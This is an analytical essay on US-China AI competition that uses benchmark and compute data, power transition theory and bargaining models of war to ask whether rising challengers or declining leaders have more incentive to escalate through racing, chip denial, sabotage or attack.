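# Rising Actors and the Incentive to Escalate AI Competition

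## Who is ahead, who is rising, and what counts as escalation

The main competitors in artificial intelligence are the United States and China, along with about ten companies in those two countries. They hold the most capable AI models, most of the chips and talent behind them, and much of the power to set rules for everyone else. The frontier order is this distribution of models, chips, talent and rule-setting power. The leader is the state or developer with the most capable AI at a given time, and a challenger is one trying to catch up with or overtake the leader. The rivalry matters because competitors in a hurry may skip safety work, and because states that fear losing may turn to coercion or even war.

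Knowing who is ahead does not settle who has the strongest incentive to escalate. Challengers have more to gain from a different order than the leader does, but a challenger that is catching up anyway can do well by keeping quiet and waiting. The leader usually has more means of coercion, and it has a reason to use them soon if its lead is shrinking, but not if its lead is growing.

### Level, trend and stake

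Discussions of AI rivalry often conflate an actor's level, trend and stake. Level is whether the actor is ahead or behind now. Trend is whether it is gaining on the others (rising) or losing ground to them (declining). Stake is how much it would gain if the frontier order changed, or lose if it did not.

Suppose developer A has 100 units of computing power and developer B has 50. A year later, A has 120 and B has 90. B has gone from half of A's capacity to three quarters, so B is a rising challenger and A is a declining leader, even though A has grown too. Suppose instead that A ends the year with 300 units and B with 100. B has doubled its capacity but fallen from half of A's to a third, so A is both the leader and the rising side. The arguments about jealous challengers or frightened leaders don't obviously apply to A in this second case, so it matters which case the real world resembles.

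Two actors with the same level and trend can have different stakes. Many developers, especially Chinese ones, publish open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, found that in 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. A government that can have models four months behind the frontier for the cost of running them may see little point in an expensive effort to overtake the leaders. Its stake is large only if the first to reach some capability gets far more than the rest, which would make a four-month lead very valuable. A company equally far behind already has a large stake if its investors expect it to take the whole market. A challenger can be a revisionist actor, which wants to change the existing distribution of capability, benefits or rules, or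 a status quo actor, which is content with it.

### Five steps of escalation

Escalation is any step that makes the rivalry faster, riskier or more hostile. Such steps fall on a rough scale:

1. **Moving faster.** An actor spends more, builds more or releases sooner than it otherwise would.
2. **Accepting more risk.** It shortens safety tests, or puts into use a system it does not fully control, to avoid losing time.
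3. **Denying a rival inputs.** It cuts off chips, chipmaking tools, talent, rented computing time or access to its own models. Export controls are the familiar case.
4. **Sabotage.** It secretly damages a rival's data centres, software or training runs.
5. **Armed attack.** It uses open force against the rival's facilities or people.

The scale runs from least to most hostile, which is not the same as least to most dangerous. Accepting more risk does nothing directly to a rival, but a badly controlled system could harm people in every country. Actors can also skip steps. For example, a state can deny chips to a rival while its own developers work at their usual pace.

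Some conduct is hard to classify as escalation because each side can sincerely describe its own step as defensive. One example is distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The US has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, which several of them deny. Distillation helps the developer that copies move faster. The developer being copied sees it as theft, and when it restricts access to its models, it denies a rival an input.

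States also differ in their means of escalation. A state whose companies design the best chips can withhold them, and a state without such chips cannot retaliate in the same way. If leading states turn out to do most of the withholding, that is only weak evidence that they are more eager to escalate, because they may simply have more to withhold.

### The frontier order in December 2026

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The main Chinese ones are Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and ByteDance (Seed).

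The most quoted measure of the gap between the two groups is Arena, a website where people see anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, producing scores like chess ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used Arena to find that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of the ranking, showed the two sides close together again in the summer. By the last week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the gap had returned to its March level. The last column of the table uses the standard chess rating formula to convert each gap into the share of votes, excluding ties, that the American model should win against the Chinese one.

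| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Expected US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| 27 July to 2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 | 13 | 52% |
| 23 to 29 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 56% |

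Stanford HAI also expresses the March gap as 2.7 percent, but that figure means little because a chess-style rating has no natural zero. The expected share of votes is easier to interpret, and it shows that ordinary users rate the models almost equally. The summer reading is also somewhat doubtful, because Qwen3.8-Max had only just entered the ranking. Its rating was 1,496 then and 1,484 by late November, when it had more than 41,000 votes.

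Rankings based on tests change more. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026 and ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best public American model on that index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a change Artificial Analysis had made to its method in the preceding weeks, which lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat. But a Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE, also shows American models clearly ahead. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) gives its November scores as 73.6 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon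 and 61.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap can also be measured by how many months ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI is part of one of the rival governments, but its results are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's.

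Opinion has shifted much more than the measured gap. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalled that some experts in 2022 gave the US a lead of three years or more, and wrote in July that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (The article ran in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.) Four months later, Tom's Hardware reported estimates of up to nine months. A lag of roughly half a year that grows and shrinks over time fits the measurements better than either a collapse or a rapid widening of the American lead. But governments act on what they believe at the time, and in July 2026 many people in Washington believed the lead was nearly gone.

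### Why chips tell a different story

The gap in computing power is far larger. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which summarises the group's November 2026 report.

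Electricity explains only part of the difference. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 946 for Colossus 2. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its computing. The rest of the difference is due to chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* notes that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese site with equal power would do about 40 percent of the work.

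A single site is only part of a country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates the national total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's. Chinese developers have also rented chips elsewhere in Asia. Even so, China's lag is long. Epoch AI's list of record holders shows a Google site reaching 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger did.

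The trend in chips depends on what one counts. The record for a single site has been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three quarters between August 2026 and early 2028, while the record would grow about sixfold over the same eighteen months at its present pace. By that measure the leader is rising, like developer A with its 300 units. Chip production shows the opposite trend. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at speed, to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from almost three times to nine. Together, these changes would reduce Nvidia's output from roughly 200 times Huawei's to roughly 100 times. Huawei's relative position would double, but it would still make only about 1 percent of what Nvidia makes.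 An official in Beijing could call that rising, while an official in Washington who looked at the absolute difference would see a growing lead.

American and Chinese models are only about half a year apart despite the large gap in hardware. This is partly because a large advantage in computing power gives a fairly short lead, as developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The estimate is rough and second-hand, but the resulting lead of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch AI measured directly.

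Scores can also make a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 at 98.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1, which mostly shows that the test had become too easy to separate them. GLM-5.2 scored 75 against 87 for Opus 4.8 on a public software test, and 42 against 61 on a private one whose tasks no developer could have trained on. GPT-5.5 scored 78 on the private test. Kimi K3 was near the top of the general rankings when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason, since a developer can copy good answers to common questions more easily than it can copy skill at long and unusual tasks. Stanford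 HAI also warns that the Arena ranking may partly reward adaptation to Arena.

Finally, a score measures the ability of only one copy of a model. The number of chips a company has determines how many copies can work at once, how many customers it can serve, and how many experiments it can run to develop the next model. Two countries with equally capable models but an eightfold difference in chips would therefore not be equal militarily or economically.

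### Three predictions

The literature on rivalry offers three answers to the question of who escalates, and they conflict.

- **Challengers push hardest.** This is the expectation of power transition theory, which locates the danger in a rising state that dislikes the existing order. If it is right, escalation should come mostly from actors that are behind, rising and revisionist, and a contented challenger should cause little trouble.
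- **Threatened leaders push hardest.** A declining leader may act early because a stronger rival could later break any bargain they strike today (a commitment problem). Escalation should then come from actors that are ahead and losing ground, before the rival draws level. A leader that is pulling away should stay calm.
- **Both push hardest near parity.** On this view the size of the gap matters more than which side of it an actor is on. Both sides should escalate when the race is close and ease off when it is not.

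Testing the third prediction requires a measure of closeness, and the result can depend on which measure is used. Researchers who study power transitions often define parity as at least 80 percent of the dominant state's capability. In November 2026, the best Chinese model had 84 percent of the leading model's score on SuperCLUE and 72 percent on the Artificial Analysis index, while China had about an eighth of the world's computing power. By the 80 percent threshold, China had reached parity on SuperCLUE but was far from it in computing power.

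The model gap narrowed in July 2026 and widened by November, which seems to offer a natural but imperfect test of what drives escalation, because escalation also changes the gap. If threatened leaders are the problem, American steps should cluster around the summer, and if parity is, Chinese steps should cluster there as well. Tom's Hardware attributes the Chinese slowdown partly to tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and to stronger defences against distillation, both of which deny a rival inputs. A leader may therefore look secure in November because of steps it took when it felt threatened in July, so the order of events matters as much as the size of the gap.

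## Power transition theory and the dissatisfied challenger

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that peace is safest when one state is clearly dominant, that war is most likely when a challenger has nearly caught up, and that the weaker of the two usually starts it. His theory was largely a reply to the older balance-of-power view, which holds that states of equal strength deter each other and that war comes when one of them grows strong enough to attack the rest.

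Organski and Kugler (1981) developed power transition theory in *The War Ledger* and tested it against the record of major wars. A large country that industrialises can grow for decades without a new ally, and its rivals cannot undo that growth by rearranging their alliances. Balance-of-power theorists, Organski and Kugler point out, assume instead that a state can do little to increase its own resources, so that it gains strength mainly by winning allies or detaching its rival's. If that were true, other states could always combine against one that became too strong.

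### From growth to challenge

The theory starts from a hierarchy of states, which Organski pictured as a pyramid with the dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below it. The dominant state and its supporters built the international order when they were strongest and chose rules that suited them. States that benefit from the order support it, while others dislike it but are too weak to change it.

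States then grow at different rates. In the theory, a state's power depends on its population, its productivity and its political capacity, which is the government's ability to draw people and money out of society for national purposes. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, give the usual formula:

power = population × GDP per head × political capacity

The first two terms multiply to GDP, so power is GDP adjusted for how much of it the government can use. Suppose the dominant state has 300 million people producing $60,000 each, and the challenger has 1.2 billion producing $12,000 each. The challenger's GDP is $14.4 trillion, or 80 percent of the dominant state's $18 trillion. If its government is four fifths as effective at raising resources, its power falls to 64 percent of the dominant state's. Political capacity can change much faster than population,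 so a reform or a political crisis can shift a state's relative power, as growth can.

A state that rises late had no part in writing the rules, and others have already shared out the benefits. According to Organski, the dominant state and its friends rarely offer newcomers more than a small part of the advantages. The newcomer's dissatisfaction is the gap between what it gets and what it thinks its strength entitles it to. Once it reaches about 80 percent of the dominant state's power, it can hope to win a war, and it may start one to rewrite the rules in its favour.

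Power transition theory explains major war by a combination of parity and dissatisfaction. A dissatisfied state far below parity has no prospect of success, and a state at parity has little reason to overturn an order that satisfies it. Greve and Levy note that some versions of the theory treat each condition as necessary for a major war, while in others the two together only make war more probable. In AI, then, catching up is not enough to make a challenger dangerous. If China could buy all the chips it wanted and had a say in the rules for AI, it would have little to gain from overturning the existing order, even at 95 percent of American capability.

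### Gilpin's costs and benefits

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, drew on economics to reach a similar view. He argued that a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and continues until the added costs of further change would equal the added benefits. He thought that leaders behave roughly as if they made these calculations, not that they actually make them.

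Suppose, for illustration, that a challenger would gain 10 units from a new set of rules. While it is weak, it has a 30 percent chance of forcing the change and would use up 5 units trying, so the expected benefit of 3 is too small to justify the attempt. A decade later it is stronger. It now has a 60 percent chance and would use up only 4 units, so the expected benefit of 6 justifies the attempt, even though the challenger's grievance has not grown. If the dominant state then concedes half of what the challenger wants, only 5 units are left to win. The expected benefit falls back to 3, less than the 4 units the attempt would use up, and the challenger should stop.

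Gilpin's account has no threshold like Organski's 80 percent. A rising state pushes for changes in rules, spheres of influence or territory as they become feasible. The same logic suggests that a challenger in AI would take the easier steps long before parity. It could build data centres faster with no prospect of beating the leader in a war, but it would need that prospect to launch an armed attack on the leader's data centres.

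The account also applies to the dominant state, because avoiding a loss counts as a benefit. A dominant state whose costs are rising faster than its resources can raise more resources through taxes, tribute or, best of all, innovation. It can also cut its costs by giving up commitments, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions to the challenger. The dominant state can also attack the challenger while it still has the advantage, which is the subject of the next section. Gilpin thought that appeasement had gained an undeserved bad name since the Munich conference of 1938, and he cited Britain's successful accommodation of the rising United States before the First World War. He also saw a risk that concessions make a state look weak, which encourages its rivals and worries its allies.

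Gilpin described his ideas as generalisations from history that nobody had yet tested scientifically, and he did not claim to predict particular events. His theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state expected to gain or lose, and almost any action will look rational afterwards if researchers are free to guess at those expectations. Organski's theory is easier to prove wrong, at least if researchers can tell which states are dissatisfied.

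### How to tell whether a state is dissatisfied

Researchers have mostly relied on indirect signs of dissatisfaction that they can collect for many countries and years. Greve and Levy review the main ones and find a problem with each.

| Indicator | Why it might show dissatisfaction | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances unlike the dominant state's | States with different allies probably have different interests | States that share interests do not always sign treaties |
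| Arms buildups | A state that plans to overturn the order needs weapons | A contented state also arms when its rival does |
| High cost of borrowing | A state that cannot finance its development gains little from the order | Lenders also charge more when they expect a war |

Organski and Kugler took the tightening of alliances as a sign that elites were willing to fight, but a state may be willing to fight because someone threatens it. They also held that satisfied powers do not fight. Greve and Levy offer Britain in 1914 and 1939 and the United States in 1917 and 1941 as counterexamples. The argument also risks being circular, because if willingness to fight counts as dissatisfaction, the claim that dissatisfied states start wars is close to true by definition.

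In *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, Gibler and Kang compared several leading indicators of satisfaction and found little correlation among them. A state can be classed as satisfied in one study and dissatisfied in another because the researchers chose different indicators. Gibler and Kang prefer the cost of borrowing, which best predicted the behaviour expected of satisfied and dissatisfied states. This is weaker evidence for the indicator than it seems, because borrowing costs rise when lenders fear war and so ought to predict conflict whether or not they measure satisfaction.

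Dory, in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)behavior*, proposes measuring states' satisfaction by how they behave toward international organisations. China would be hard to classify this way. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, describe China as a defender of many existing institutions that is also trying, with partial success, to build new ones. Mazarr (2022), in *The problem is not a power transition*, quotes another scholar's description of China as "a strongly dissatisfied power". Both descriptions could be right, since a state can value the United Nations and still resent American control over advanced chips.

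Greve and Levy recommend supplementing the statistics with case studies of what leaders said, especially in private. This method has its own bias, because leaders voice grievances more often than contentment. But it can reveal dissatisfaction with status, which the other measures miss. A state may receive a fair share of trade and still feel that others deny it the rank it has earned.

Status also complicates the idea that challengers have the stronger motive. In psychology, prospect theory holds that people feel losses more than equal gains and take bigger risks to avoid them. A declining leader should therefore take more risks to keep its rank than a challenger takes to improve its own, provided the challenger judges its position against its current rank. But a challenger may instead compare its current rank with a higher one that it once held or has come to expect, and so already see itself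 as having lost something. China's official goal of "national rejuvenation" suggests a comparison with the past. If Chinese leaders think in those terms, both sides could see themselves as defending what is theirs, and both would be inclined to take risks.

### AI as a source of national power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August, argues that power transition theory is well suited to AI. It treats AI as a technology that reshapes the sources of power, whereas scholars of the US-China rivalry tend to treat it as a separate capability or a matter for one sector. The theory already derives power from demographic, economic and political capacity, so it can accommodate a technology that affects all three. The argument is conceptual and concerns how AI may change the ways states gain and lose capacity.

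AI can affect each input. AI agents can do work that would otherwise need more people, better tools can raise output per worker, and governments can use AI to collect taxes or monitor citizens. The effect on population would change the usual forecasts most. Mazarr cites projections that China's population will fall from about 1.4 billion to between 500 and 800 million by 2100, and counts this among the reasons China will not overtake the United States. If copies of a model can replace the missing workers, the shrinking population matters less and the number of chips matters more. This might not help China, which is much further behind in chips than in models.

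Since the inputs multiply, AI changes the balance only if it helps one side more than the other. If it raises productivity by 30 percent in both countries, both become richer but the ratio between them stays the same. A model's test scores are not power in Organski's sense, so parity on a benchmark such as SuperCLUE matters little unless Chinese models raise China's output or make its government more capable.

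Power transition theory fits AI competition only loosely, in two respects. Organski was describing changes that take decades, whereas the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed and widened again within a single year. He also wanted to explain major wars, so using the theory to predict spending races or chip bans assumes that the same motives drive these milder steps. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

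### When the challenge comes

A more general difficulty is that the theory does not specify when the challenger will act. Greve and Levy point out that a rising state which attacks before overtaking its rival is still the weaker side and will probably lose. A few more years of growth would improve its chances, so it would do better to wait. The dominant state can see this too and may decide to fight first. It is therefore odd to expect the challenger to start the war just as it approaches equality.

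Defenders of the theory can answer that parity is a precondition for war but does not determine when it begins. Greve and Levy find support for this in the 1894 war between Japan and China. Japan went through several earlier crises with China but chose war only after reaching parity. Waiting also makes sense only for a state that expects to keep rising. A challenger that thinks its growth is about to stall may decide that its chances will never be better.

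Critics who study bargaining argue that if everyone can see the challenger rising, the dominant state can make small concessions along the way, so grievances never build up into a cause for war. Organski would reply that dominant states rarely concede enough. The theory then needs a further explanation of why they would refuse concessions less damaging than a war.

### Whether there is a transition at all

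Mazarr denies that China is overtaking the United States. He expects China to approach the American level of power without matching it, because of debt, slowing productivity and an ageing, shrinking population. He also thinks it is a mistake to compare only the two states, since a China that tried to overthrow the order would face America's allies as well. He puts China's 2021 GDP at $17.7 trillion and that of the United States at $23 trillion. Adding Japan, Australia and Taiwan brings the American side to $30.7 trillion, and the European Union would add over $17 trillion. China's GDP is 77 percent of that of the United States alone, 58 percent of the smaller coalition's and about 37 percent of the larger one's.

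By the two-country measure, China nearly reached Organski's 80 percent threshold in 2021 but has since fallen back, partly because of a weaker yuan and higher American inflation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts Chinese GDP at around 65 percent of American GDP in his reply to critics in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). To get from 65 to 80 percent, China's economy would have to grow by 23 percent relative to America's, which would take between ten and eleven years if it grew two percentage points faster every year. If AI then added two points to American growth but none to China's, that lead would disappear and China would never reach the threshold. But China already ranks first in GDP measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for lower Chinese prices, so whether it has passed the threshold depends on which GDP one uses.

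Unlike Mazarr, He and colleagues think America's relative decline appears inevitable, but they doubt it will lead to war between the United States and its challenger. Nuclear weapons make such a war far more destructive than the wars from which Organski drew his theory, current military technology favours defence, and states increasingly compete through economic pressure and rival institutions. He and colleagues also expect AI to spread power to companies and other private actors, which would make a pyramid of states a less and less accurate description of the world. They accept only one exception: a foolproof offensive weapon in the hands of a single great power could make war more likely. They think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so fast.

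Mazarr is less reassuring about war than his view of Chinese power might suggest, because he thinks a challenger with a strong enough grievance can start a war without any prospect of becoming the dominant power. He thinks Japan did this between the world wars. In his view, power transition theory was right about dissatisfaction but put too much weight on overtaking. He advises finding ways for China to become at least partly satisfied within the existing order.

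American export controls on chips slow China's growth in computing power and so may keep it further from parity, but they also give China a new reason to resent the international order. If a challenge requires both parity and dissatisfaction, controls could work by preventing parity, however angry they make the Chinese government. If Mazarr is right that dissatisfaction contributes more to the danger than parity does, controls could raise the risk of conflict even while they hold China back. He made this point about the American semiconductor restrictions of October 2022. Power transition theory in its original form provides no way to determine which effect is larger.

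### Inventing AI and spreading it

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), disputes that being first matters much. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they can transform most of an economy. Ding argues that a state rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whereas the usual explanation is that it rises by dominating the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools spread widely through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further in the American economy. In Ding's view, a broad supply of ordinary engineers made the difference, more than a small number of brilliant ones. On that basis he thinks the United States is better placed than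 China in AI.

If Ding is right, a country that gets a new model six months late but uses it in most of its firms will end up stronger than one that gets it first but uses it in only a few. A challenger would then have little reason to take risks to be first, and a leader would have little reason to panic about losing a lead of a few months. Gilpin also wrote about diffusion, but he meant the spread of techniques from advanced states to their rivals, which erodes the leader's advantage. Ding means the spread of a technology within a country, which can continue even if rivals copy it.

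Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that the benefits arrive so slowly that a power transition is under way decades before anyone sees it. David Kang thinks population explains more than diffusion does. Japan was too small to catch the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match it. Ding replies that great powers need efficiency as well as size. He notes that Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, closer than China's is now.

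Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own diffusion. Ding's historical cases involve long delays, since engineers had to learn the new technology and firms had to reorganise around it. If AI can do much of that work itself, the delay could shrink, and a lead of a few months at the frontier could become a larger economic lead than it would have been with electricity. Ding's argument is also about productivity, so it does not show that being first is unimportant for a cyber weapon, which can do its damage in days.

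Even where Ding's argument holds, chips are no less worth fighting over, because a country needs them to run AI throughout its economy. A challenger that no longer cared about being first would still want them and would still resent a leader that withheld them.

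## Why a declining side may act first

Power transition theory has trouble explaining why a rising challenger would start a war while it is still weaker. The bargaining theory of war avoids this problem because it predicts that the declining side will move first. The theory starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off than a war. In a 1995 article, James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced Fearon's answers to two.

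One cause of war is poor information. A state that does not know how strong or determined its rival is may offer too little, and it cannot rely on what the rival tells it, because every state has a reason to exaggerate. The other cause is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides have all the information they need, because no court can make the side that will be stronger later keep its word. Fearon also suggested that states might fight over something they cannot divide. Powell replies that they could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of war. They don't, because the loser could refuse to accept the result, which is also a commitment problem.

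Better intelligence about a rival's AI data centres and models would help when the problem is poor information, but it would not solve a commitment problem and might make fighting start sooner. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as the power to set the rules for AI, that yields 1 unit of benefit in every period. Each state values a benefit one period away at 0.9 times the same benefit today, so holding the prize for good is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. A war imposes a one-time loss of 1 unit on each side, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

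The declining side has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it and 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the rising side. These payoffs total 8, whereas peace would give the two sides 10 to share.

Now suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the next period and stay there. A war will then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the declining side, so if the riser sets the terms from then on, the riser will offer nothing. The most the riser can offer now is all of today's prize, which makes peace worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the declining side. Fighting now is worth 3, so the declining side fights.

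The riser would gladly promise more, since it would rather give the other side 4 in total and keep 6 than fight today for 5. But once its own chance of winning is 0.9, it can get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting, so it will not honour any deal that leaves it with less than 8. That leaves at most 2 for the declining side, which makes peace worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to it, so fighting is slightly better for the declining side than even the most generous credible deal.

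Peace is possible if the shift is smaller. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.35, a war in the next period will still be worth 2.5 to it, and peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 even if the riser sets the later terms. The riser could keep the peace by handing over three quarters of today's prize and offering terms worth 2.5 from the next period on.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning still falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but by 0.05 in each of six periods. In each period, the rising side can then match what the declining side would expect to gain by fighting if it gives up between half and three quarters of that period's prize, so there is no war. A sudden fall is dangerous because the rising side can hand over only one period's prize before it becomes strong enough to break its promises.

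Powell gives a general condition for this. With the numbers above, there will be war if

0.9 × (riser's war value next period) − (riser's war value now) > 10 − (both sides' war values now)

No bargain holds when the riser's power grows over one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. When the declining side's chance drops to 0.1, the growth is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the saving is 2, so no bargain holds.

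The rising side, by contrast, does better by waiting. A war today is worth 5 to it, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, even if it gives up all of today's prize. It should therefore avoid conflict until the shift is complete, whereas power transition theory predicts that a dissatisfied rising side will attack at about parity. Dissatisfaction plays no part in this calculation. The declining side may be content with today's division and fight only because it expects a worse one.

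### Shifts that the two sides cause themselves

In the example, power shifts because of outside causes, such as faster economic growth. Powell shows that the same condition also applies to two situations where the states' own choices shift power.

One reason a declining side may act first is that striking first can bring an advantage. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are competing for, and both sides are patient. Then no peaceful division is safe if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Cyber weapons could have this effect, since an attack that relies on an unknown software flaw may work only until the other side finds and fixes it.

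The other situation is a concession that itself makes the rival stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, and in AI the obvious case is selling a rival advanced chips. Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to ever larger demands and finally to war, provided that each one changes the balance of power only a little. War comes when a concession makes the balance jump, and in Powell's version of the model the jump must again be at least 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. Chips are easy to sell in small lots, so on this reasoning a chip trade is less dangerous than it looks, unless one more shipment would let the buyer cross a threshold that greatly shifts the balance.

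Powell adds another route to war that requires no shift in power. A state that can deter its rival indefinitely may find the expense so unbearable that it attacks to end it. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A leader in AI that had to outspend its challenger every year, with no end in sight, could also come to see attacking as a way to end the expense, even if it never expected to lose.

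### When the leader declines and when the laggard does

The declining side can be a leader whose challenger is catching up or a laggard falling permanently further behind. The laggard's case is less familiar, but more alarming under some accounts of advanced AI. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, a small lead could grow into a very large one, and the laggard's position today may be the best it will ever have.

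In Powell's condition, "fighting" can be any inefficient use of power that locks in a share of the benefits, and he also applies the condition to coups and civil wars. In AI, it could be sabotage or a ban on chip exports that cripples the rival's industry. The table applies the worked example to three declining sides, each with invented odds of winning such a contest. The last column gives the most that peace could be worth to the declining side, on the best terms the rising side could credibly promise.

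| Declining side | Chance now | Chance later | Value of acting now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader whose challenger catches up | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Laggard that the leader leaves behind | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Distant laggard that the leader leaves behind | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The leader and the nearer laggard each lose 0.3 and both act, but the leader gains more by acting because it has more to lock in. The distant laggard loses everything it had but does not act, because its chances were so poor to begin with that the leader can dissuade it by offering half of one period's prize. The laggards to worry about are therefore those that are close enough to do real damage now but fear they will soon fall too far behind to do so.

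Less damaging forms of coercion give a declining side more reason to act first. Suppose sabotage were as likely as war to win the prize but imposed a loss of only 0.25 on each side. A side with a 0.4 chance of winning today would then act if it expected its chance to fall below 0.28, whatever the rising side credibly promised. If the loss were 1, the chance would have to fall below 0.12. Real sabotage is unlikely to settle a rivalry for good, which weakens the comparison, but it is plausible that states would take less damaging, deniable steps in response to shifts in power that would never justify a war.

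The two sides' chances add up to one in this model, so they cannot both be declining. But both can believe they are, since AI models and data centres show different trends. Washington can believe that China is catching up while Beijing believes that America is pulling away. Each would then have the declining side's reason to act early.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Their working paper, also issued by the American think tank RAND, sets out a framework of variables that shape the risk and works through three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but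 that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

That is roughly the pattern in the table, where the leader has the stronger motive. A state that already has AGI also knows what it could lose, while a state that is behind has to guess whether and when its rival will succeed.

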